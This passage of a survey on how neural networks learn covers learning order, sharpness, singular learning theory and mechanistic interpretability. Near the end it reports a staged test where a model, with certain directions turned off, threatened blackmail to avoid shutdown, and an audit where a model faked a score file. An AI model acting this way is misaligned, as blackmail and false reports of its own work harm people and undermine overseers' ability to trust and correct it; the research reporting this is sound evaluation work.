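Several assumptions behind the exact solution are unrealistic. The solution describes gradient descent on all the data at once, whereas developers normally use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the resulting noise delays the learning of each pattern but doesn't change the order. Their derivation assumes that the starting weights line up with the patterns and that the layers are balanced, but the order was the same in experiments without those conditions. Still, according to *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), it isn't clear whether patterns are always learned one after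 another when they all influence each other.

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a proof that some two-layer nonlinear networks also learn in stages when the answer depends on only a few of the inputs. The wait before each stage depends on how many inputs the network must combine at once. Nobody has an exact account of this kind for the networks in everyday use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet fully established the connection in realistic transformers, the design behind most language models.

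### Simple statistics first

Experiments show a similar order in real networks, for which there is no exact theory. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes a "distributional simplicity bias", in which networks learn the simplest statistics of their inputs first. For pictures, they start with the average brightness of each pixel, then learn how pairs of pixels vary together, and then learn relationships among three or more pixels.

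*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports two tests of the idea that networks learn the simple statistics of their data first. For the first, the researchers edited images from one class so that their simple statistics matched those of another. Networks early in training classified the edited images as members of the other class. For the second, they generated artificial images that shared the simple statistics of the training set but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks classified these images well early in training but later lost the ability, because they had come to depend on structure that the artificial images lack.

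*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that the pattern extends beyond classifiers to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. It also cites earlier studies that found the pattern in networks trained to predict the next token. In text, the simplest statistics are the frequencies of single words and of adjacent pairs (bigrams). Biderman and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Saphra and Lopez in which representations of syntax emerged before those of meaning, which is a similar order at a higher level.

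Any curve is a sum of waves, and a related finding, called spectral bias, is that networks tend to fit the slow waves before the fast ones. In the lazy case, this happens because the error in each component of the target shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the architecture and the inputs, and slow waves tend to have higher rates. If a slow wave has rate 1 and a fast one has rate 0.01, then at time 5 less than 1% of the error in the slow wave remains, compared with 95% of the error in the fast one. Stopping training at that point gives a smooth function without the penalty for wiggles that Wilson used with the polynomial.

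These results are good evidence about the order of learning but weaker evidence about the finished model, because a network that trains for long enough also learns the complicated statistics if they reduce the loss. The order affects the finished model most when an early pattern removes the error that a later one would have reduced, as with colour and shape.

### The edge of stability

Researchers in learning mechanics have also found regularities in how the weights move. One involves sharpness, the curvature of the loss landscape in its steepest direction. When they train a typical network by gradient descent on all the data at once, the sharpness rises for a while and then hovers around 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They call this the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues show it for three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, each with several learning rates.

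A one-weight example explains the number. If the loss is ½*hw*², a bowl with curvature *h*, each step replaces *w* with (1 − η*h*)*w*. With η = 0.1 and *h* = 15, the weight is multiplied by −0.5, so it overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. With *h* = 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and every step lands further away than the last. The weight diverges when *h* is greater than 2/η, which here is 20.

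Training need not diverge once the sharpness passes that line, because the curvature of a real landscape isn't constant and the swings reduce it. Suppose the loss is ½*vw*², where *v* is a second weight that sets the curvature in the direction of *w*. Gradient descent lowers *v* at every step, by an amount proportional to *w*². If *v* starts at 25 and *w* at 1, *w* swings to −1.5, then 2.2, then −3.3, and reaches about −9 after seven steps. By then *v* has fallen to about 17, and the swings start to shrink. Simon and colleagues describe a general version of this argument, whose quantitative predictions match real training runs.

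The learning rate therefore affects where training goes as well as how fast it gets there. A rate of 0.01 allows a sharpness of about 200, whereas a rate of 0.1 holds it near 20. Work from 2025 found that the whole path of gradient descent on realistic networks closely follows a smooth path with an added penalty on curvature, and the learning rate helps set the strength of that penalty. The penalty accounts for some of the preference for flat solutions that Wilson relies on. But Simon and colleagues note that there is no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and that it remains unclear why limiting it sometimes improves generalisation. The theory is also less complete for SGD and for the more elaborate optimisers that developers use on large models.

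### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed singular learning theory for more than two decades. Researchers have recently applied it to neural networks in a programme called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training. Simon and colleagues think this programme shares their goal but uses different tools.

When a statistical model is singular, it is usually because different weights give the same function. In the two-weight network above, for example, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) both multiply the input by 6. Classical statistics assumes that there is a single best setting of the weights, like the lowest point of a bowl. In a singular model the best settings form a curve, a surface or something more complicated, so the classical formulas don't apply.

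Singular learning theory describes such a region with a number called the local learning coefficient, or λ. It measures how quickly the set of good weight settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Take all the settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε their volume is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ. With two weights, for example:

| Loss | Settings within ε of the minimum | λ |
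|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | a disc of area πε | 1 |
| *w*₁² (*w*₂ has no effect) | a strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| *w*₁⁴ (*w*₂ has no effect) | a strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

If ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the disc loses 99% of its area, the first strip loses 90%, and the second loses about 68%. A low λ therefore means that good settings are plentiful. In an ordinary bowl with *d* weights, λ is *d*/2, so it depends only on the number of weights. In a singular model λ can be far lower, so a network with millions of weights can count as simple.

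The theory links λ to learning through Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It starts with a probability for every setting and raises or lowers each one according to how well that setting predicts the data. After *n* examples, a setting with average loss *L* has had its probability multiplied by e^(−*nL*), before rescaling so that the total is 1. Within a region, settings whose loss is much more than 1/*n* above the region's minimum hardly count. The region's total probability is therefore roughly e^(−*nL*), with *L* now its minimum loss, times the volume of settings within 1/*n* of that minimum, which is proportional to *n*^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

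*n* × loss + λ log *n*

plus smaller terms. The learner puts most of its probability on the region where this quantity is lowest. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards simplicity.

Levine gives another reason to care about λ. If the model can represent the truth exactly, a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data exceeds the unavoidable error by about λ/*n*. Unlike the compression bound, this is an average-case result. It also avoids one difficulty with Kolmogorov complexity, because λ is determined by the network and the source of the data and doesn't depend on a choice of programming language. But λ, too, applies only to new data from the same source.

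### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

Because the loss term grows faster than the λ term, a Bayesian learner can favour different solutions at different amounts of data. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the expansion to compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complicated one. Suppose the accurate solution fits perfectly and has λ = 50, while the simple one has 0.01 more loss per example and λ = 10. Leaving out the smaller terms, the totals are:

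| Examples | Simple solution | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 192 | 461 |
| 43,000 | 537 | 533 |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 576 |

The learner favours the solution with the lower total. This is the simple solution as long as *n*/log *n* is below 4,000 (the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss), which holds up to about 43,000 examples. At 10,000 examples the totals differ by 268, which corresponds to odds of e²⁶⁸ to 1 in favour of the simple solution.

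Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a safety problem here. Suppose the exact solution is the behaviour the developers intended, and the simple one is a shortcut that matches it on most training examples. Even if the training data completely specify the intended behaviour, the model may still learn the shortcut unless there are enough examples where the two differ.

More data doesn't help if both solutions fit equally well. The loss terms then cancel, and the solution with the lower λ is more probable at every dataset size, by odds that grow as *n* raised to the difference in λ. If "sort by colour" had a λ just 1 lower than "sort by shape", the odds in its favour after a thousand pictures of red circles and blue squares would be roughly a thousand to one. *Patterning* (2026) tries to use this to influence which of several equally accurate algorithms a network learns, by treating λ as a target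 when shaping the training process. Levine cautions that nothing in the theory makes the low-λ solution the intended one.

### Stages in a small transformer

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used λ to look for stages in the training of a language model with about three million weights. Calculating λ exactly is not feasible for such a model, so they estimated it at many checkpoints. From each checkpoint they took noisy training steps, with a penalty that kept the weights nearby, and measured the average rise in loss. A small rise means that many nearby settings of the weights are also good, so λ is low.

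They then plotted the estimates over the course of training and used the places where the curve flattened out as boundaries between stages. This gave five stages, and they checked each for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned bigrams, predicting each token from the one before |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and began to use word position |
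| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, began to look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads completed an "induction circuit", which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

After "Harry Potter" has appeared once in the input, the induction circuit lets a model predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Parts of the circuit began to connect during the second stage, before this had any measurable effect on the model's output. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages.

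A second, smaller transformer, trained to work out a linear rule from examples in its input, produced a more worrying result. It first learned to ignore the examples and give the best average answer, and then learned to use them. In later stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The ordinary test loss improved steadily during these stages, while λ fell sharply.

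The experiment shows that changes in λ and changes in the model tend to occur together, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that one causes the other. They also based their choice of behavioural measures partly on earlier research into this type of model, so the match was less surprising than it would have been in an unfamiliar type. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a sudden change in an overall measure doesn't imply a sudden change in any single component, which limits how much a stage boundary can reveal about the mechanism behind it.

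In the first model, λ fell during the third stage, and in the second it fell over two long stages. Hoogland and colleagues know of no full explanation for these falls. Linear networks only become more complicated as they learn, and the standard example in singular learning theory also moves from simple to complicated. The falls are still consistent with the expansion, because a learner can improve its total by lowering λ at constant loss. Other researchers have seen networks become simpler in grokking, where a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

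### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

The most serious objection to this programme is that nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. The figure of 43,000 examples applies to a Bayesian learner, so we can't use it to predict how many training steps gradient descent would take to switch solutions.

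Researchers in the programme accept this. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory of stages as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, with only a conjectured link to SGD. An experiment cited by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues gives some encouraging evidence for the link. Transformers trained by SGD first approached a general solution with a lower λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that memorised the training tasks. A Bayesian learner does much the same as its data increase.

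*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out one argument for a closer link, which is that SGD is itself a rough kind of Bayesian sampling. Choosing batches at random adds noise to the weight updates, so after long training the weights move among good settings in proportion to something like a Bayesian probability. The argument assumes, among other things, that the batches are small compared with the dataset and that the noise changes only slowly as the weights change.

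The second assumption looks doubtful. In the linear networks that Corlouer and colleagues studied, the noise along each pattern peaked while the network was learning that pattern and then died away. If the labels contained no errors, each pattern settled at a single value, just as it would without the noise. Corlouer and colleagues also cite work in which SGD got stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not.

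*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, August 2026) studies what noisy gradient descent does once the loss has reached zero. In one case of Larsson's example, the loss is *w*₁⁴*w*₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the perfect solutions form two crossing lines. The value of λ is 1/2 on the line where *w*₂ = 0 and 1/4 on the line where *w*₁ = 0.

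Suppose training has reached the first line, at *w*₁ = 1. The loss is zero everywhere along it, so plain gradient descent would stop there. But noise keeps moving *w*₂ slightly away from zero, and the gradient then pushes both weights towards zero. The average pull on *w*₁ towards the crossing is 2/*w*₁, which is 2 at a distance of 1 and 20 at a distance of 0.1. When the weights reach the crossing they move onto the other line, where λ is lower, and stay on it. For a much wider class of losses, Larsson derives a likely form of this motion, in which the weights pass through regions of lower and lower λ.

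This is the best theoretical reason so far to expect gradient descent to share the Bayesian preference for low λ. It has important limits, which Larsson states. The analysis assumes noise that is equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise in real SGD. The loss has to be an analytic function (an especially smooth kind), which rules out some common network designs. Larsson doesn't prove that the weights converge to the motion described. The result also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns the loss over the whole distribution the data come from. Finally, Larsson's analysis starts from zero loss, so it can't explain which solution a network reaches first.

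Some practical work avoids the gap. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) builds a Bayesian model of the weights around each checkpoint that SGD produced, so researchers can study the checkpoint with Bayesian tools without assuming that SGD chose it in a Bayesian way. This justifies using λ to measure the checkpoint, but not to predict where training will go.

Levine calls the relationship between the two kinds of learning a central open question and suggests starting with deep linear networks, where theorists understand both. As the loss falls in steps during training, λ, the Bayesian theory's measure of complexity, ought to rise in matching steps. At present nobody can state this precisely, because the usual definition of λ applies at a minimum, and on each flat stretch between drops the network is near a saddle point, where the loss can still decrease.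 Levine's open problem is to find a version of λ that works at saddle points, calculate it for the linear network, and prove or refute that it rises at every step.

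## The view that a model is a set of mechanisms to be reverse-engineered

The local learning coefficient measures how complicated a network's solution is, but two networks with the same coefficient can compute different things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the algorithm in a network's weights, which they expect to explain how the network generalises. For example, someone who knew that a network separated red circles from blue squares by colour could predict how it would classify a red square.

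### What a mechanistic explanation has to do

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that researchers who explain a neural network want to explain how it generalises. A network that generalises has picked up some structure from its training data. In their view, its internal steps are already an explanation of its answers, and researchers can try to extract that explanation.

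They set four conditions for such an explanation:

- It is about the network itself, and not the larger system of prompts, tools and repeated sampling that developers build around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network. A convenient fiction that happens to give good predictions doesn't qualify.
- It is causal, and goes step by step from input to output without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could prove it wrong.

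An explanation must match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. If a network adds two numbers correctly, the description "it adds" predicts every output, but it would fit a network that had memorised a table of sums just as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness. They want explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate values in the explanation to match the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The internal steps matter for generalisation because a memorised table and a method of adding can give the same answer for every tested sum but different answers for untested ones.

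### Features and circuits

Mechanistic explanations describe a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a variable the network computes with, such as whether the text is in French. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out an identifiable step, such as combining two features into a third.

Features are hard to find because they rarely correspond to single neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore usually look for directions, meaning particular combinations of activations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a sum

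*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

The *d*'s are a fixed dictionary of directions, often many thousands, and the *f*'s measure how strongly each direction is present for a given input. In the basic version, training penalises both the error in the sum and the total of the *f*'s, so that only a few directions are active at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a direction and name it.

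A label for what a network's activations represent is only a hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests for whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the network mistake the property. A direction that is active on French text passes only the first test until someone intervenes on it to check the other two.

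### How a small transformer adds

The standard example of a fully reverse-engineered mechanism is a network that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs.

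It learned an algorithm based on rotation. For a modulus *P*, the network places each number *a* on a circle at an angle of 2π*ka*/*P*, by storing the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number *k* is called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network does with a school identity:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

(There is a similar identity for the sine.) Finally, the model gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P*). A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

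Take 3 + 4 with modulus 5, where the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The angles add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. The scores are:

| Candidate answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

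Frequency 1 alone also gives positive scores to the neighbouring answers 1 and 3, and adding frequency 2 cancels them. The extra frequencies matter more with a modulus of 113, where frequency 1 alone would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

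Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, while removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas didn't change accuracy. So the account matches the intermediate steps, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. It also explains why the network is right about the roughly 8,900 sums it wasn't trained on, since the rotation works the same way for every pair of numbers.

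### Grokking

The same network is the best-known case of grokking. It got all the training sums right early on, but did badly on the other sums until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and didn't use the five frequencies at all. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually came to rely on them, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The test loss dropped and accuracy suddenly jumped only after the network had built the general algorithm, when it shed its memorised answers.

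The cause seems to be weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rotation needs smaller weights than the memorised table does, so weight decay favours it once both work. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, these networks didn't grok. The algorithm alone therefore explains why the finished network handles new sums, but to explain why training settled on that algorithm, we also need to know how Nanda and colleagues trained the network.

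They also acknowledge that the work took a great deal of manual effort on a tiny network with one task, and that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

### One algorithm or several

Other networks that learn the same task don't always use the same circuit. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method described above "the Clock" and reports that networks with a similar structure often use a different one, "the Pizza". Some networks contain several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side.

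A Pizza network averages the two numbers' points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies at the angle halfway between them, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart they are. With modulus 5, the sums 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2. For 3 + 4, the average is at 252°, at a distance of 0.81 from the centre. For 0 + 2, it is in the opposite direction, at 72°, at a distance of 0.31. Later steps have to turn both averages into the same answer, whereas a Clock network gets that answer directly.

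This seemed to suggest that networks trained on one task would not all share one explanation. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

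A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but McCracken and colleagues found that the neurons do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of candidate answers that are close together when you count round the circle in steps of a certain size. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the answer is where the groups overlap. This description fitted Clocks, Pizzas and plain feedforward networks, with up to four layers. McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number found in trained networks grew at that rate.

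It seems fair to call this one algorithm if the goal is to predict the networks' answers, but anyone editing a network would still need to know which circuit it contains.

### Induction heads

Modular addition is an artificial task. The best-studied mechanism in language models is the induction head, part of the circuit that lets a model predict "Potter" after "Harry" once the full name has appeared. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it works:

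1. An attention head in an early layer copies into each position a record of the token before it. The position of "Potter" now holds the information that "Harry" came before.
2. When "Harry" appears again, the induction head looks for positions with "Harry" in that record and finds "Potter".
3. It raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

This procedure does not depend on which tokens are involved. Researchers identify induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it, and such text is unlikely to appear in the training data. The circuit is therefore a small, clear example of a mechanism that explains success on unfamiliar inputs.

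Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use what is in its input to make better predictions, with no change to its weights. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In 34 transformers, in-context learning improved sharply during training when induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models they had only correlations, which they rated as weaker evidence.

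Later work has narrowed the claim. In-context learning can also mean learning a task from a few examples, and copying isn't enough for many such tasks. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt. The model can't copy "Cairo" because it isn't in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as "give the capital". If researchers insert that output into a run where the examples have the wrong answers, the model becomes more likely to answer correctly.

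Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and function-vector heads from 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. At first, removing induction heads seemed to hurt learning from examples. But some induction heads also behave like function-vector heads. When the researchers kept those, in models with over a billion weights, removing the other induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did serious damage even when the strongest induction heads stayed. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, induction heads mattered more in models above a certain size. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how to define in-context learning.

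Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, but they never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which may be related and whose outputs act much like function vectors.

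Even plain copying doesn't depend on induction heads alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined. Removing the top one clearly reduced copying in three of them but had little effect in GPT-2 models, and removing the feedforward block in the same layer did as much harm or more. Theorists can now say something about when induction heads form, which Nanda and colleagues could not do for grokking. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length.

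### From single traces to general mechanisms in large models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The method produces a graph of the features that were active on one prompt and how they affected each other and the output. People originally had to label the features by hand, but *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates this step with a language model. Each graph, however detailed, still explains only a single output.

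Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, later found a general mechanism in the same model. They studied how it predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not line lengths, so it has to compute how long a line is. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line. If the next word is "tin", it stays on the same line.

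A graph for this prompt showed features for the position in the line, the line width and the number of characters left. The researchers then wrapped varied prose at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. They found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions of its activations. Ten features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Some attention heads in effect rotate this curve against a similar one for line width, so they respond strongly when a certain number of characters remain. The model then combines the number remaining with the length of the word it is about to write.

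The character count passes the three tests for a representation. Gurnee and colleagues could read it from the activations with good accuracy. Deleting the six dimensions worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activations for 42 characters with those for another count, the model broke lines as if the new count were correct. They also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the counting. An account that helps researchers find new failures is more useful than one that fits only the examples it came from. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be unusually clean because the model does the task so well. They add that their geometric approach takes a lot of work and suits known quantities, such as a count, better than complex concepts.

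*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a mechanism with a much wider role. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts so that each direction reflects how the model uses a concept in general rather than in one prompt. They call this set of directions the J-space, after the Jacobian, the table of derivatives they averaged.

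Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the tests. Given a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model activates a "spider" direction before answering 8. When the researchers swapped that direction for the "ant" direction, the model answered 6. In four prompts about France, swapping the "France" direction for the "China" direction changed the answers to China's capital, language, continent and currency. One representation therefore feeds several computations.

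Other abilities don't depend on the J-space. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer when it had to name the language of a passage, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. With the J-space removed, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

One experiment gives evidence about whether good behaviour generalises. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and has the chance to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The unmodified model never did so, but directions for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails. With these and similar directions turned off, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour in the test may therefore have depended partly on signs that the scenario was staged. Turning the directions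 off could also have disturbed something else, so the result is a better reason to distrust the test than to predict what the model would do in a real case.

The researchers call their method imperfect. It mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and the number of directions that may be active at once is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

### Objections to the evidence

Biderman and colleagues, who want researchers to study training, complain that most circuit analyses examine one model, and often only one checkpoint. Usually nobody knows whether a circuit found in GPT-2 Small also exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a run with another seed. Researchers who examine a single checkpoint can also misjudge what a part is for. For example, studying neurons that respond to only one class of image once seemed a promising way to understand networks, but later studies found that such neurons can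 harm performance and are left over from early training.

The usual reply is that mechanisms are stable when described at the right level. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and co-authors that followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes. The general mechanisms stayed the same, though the components carrying them out kept changing. McCracken and colleagues argue something similar about modular addition. But Biderman and colleagues also cite cases in which even the general mechanism varied, along with the model's behaviour on unusual inputs, so researchers have to check for stability each time.

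Sparse autoencoders have drawn more specific criticism. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can learn different features, which shouldn't happen if the features are simply the model's own variables. Heap and co-authors found that autoencoders also give plausible-looking features for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Some of the apparent meaning must therefore come from the input data or from the people who name the features. Adebayo and co-authors, including Kim, had found the same problem with heat maps in 2018.

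The toy case shows how the data can determine a feature. Suppose a network represents "red" and "circle" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and every red thing in the data is a circle. To represent a red circle, a dictionary with separate entries uses both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with one diagonal entry for "red circle" uses it at strength √2, about 1.41. Both reproduce the activations exactly, so the penalty on total strength favours the combined entry. A researcher who looked at that feature would learn nothing about how the network treats a red square, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

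A related problem affects directions that researchers find without an autoencoder. Bolukbasi and co-authors found that neurons and directions in BERT, an older language model, can seem to represent simple concepts only because the dataset being examined covers a narrow range of text. Biderman and colleagues conclude that an interpretation should have to predict behaviour on different data, chosen so that the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail.

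Defenders can accept most of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that no method is free of theory, and that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at once. If that assumption is wrong, the features may be wrong too. Gurnee and colleagues treat dictionary features as a starting point. They got theirs from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and they complain that such dictionaries break a model into a multitude of small pieces, which they call a "complexity tax". Similar character-count features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split into narrower ones. More importantly, intervening on the model's activations changed its behaviour. A feature from an untrained network couldn't pass that test, because the network has no ability for the feature to support. The objections are therefore strong against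 features that researchers have only named, and much weaker against mechanisms that they have tested by intervention and on new data.

### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

Researchers also differ over how much of a model they hope to understand. The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer whole models. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues said their ultimate goal was to do this for frontier language models, with up to trillions of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption this would require the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems, given enough time and good explanations, while its strong form extends this to everything important. Both forms would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle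 is true, and think that disproving even the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider the field's direction.

The pragmatic aim is to understand enough of a model to do a particular job. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while guarantees about a critical system would need a much more precise one. Anthropic calls the J-space a practically useful tool, whatever its philosophical significance. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead, and a direction for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false numbers. For auditing, a method is useful if it catches misbehaviour that other checks miss, even if most of the model remains unexplained.

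Identifying one mechanism in a model is not enough to predict how the model will generalise, because a mechanism nobody has found may determine its output on unfamiliar inputs. Nanda and colleagues could largely rule this out for modular addition, since the network did better when they removed everything from its output except the five frequencies used by the mechanism they had identified. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, so describing it does not rule out other mechanisms.

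## The view that a model's failures follow from the task it was trained on

Researchers can consider what kind of system a model's training task would produce, and predict where such a system will fail. Unlike reverse-engineering the model's mechanisms, this does not require access to its weights, which companies keep private for many leading models.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, call this the teleological approach, from *telos*, Greek for "goal". They borrow it from biology and cognitive science. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food. Someone who knew how the two species feed could have predicted this without studying their brains. A trait that evolved for one purpose can also cause problems when it is used for another. Humans walk upright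 on a spine that evolved for four-legged animals, which is one reason so many people have back pain.

### From next-word prediction to predicted failures

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of internet text, a task called autoregression. People then use the model to do arithmetic or write code. McCoy and colleagues expected the original task to leave traces in this later work, and made three predictions:

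- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex, because the training text contains more examples of the common ones.
- Models will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text.
- Models will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

They applied these predictions even to tasks with one right answer, where probability shouldn't matter. They claimed only that models will make more mistakes on the harder versions, not that models can't do them.

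The second prediction comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

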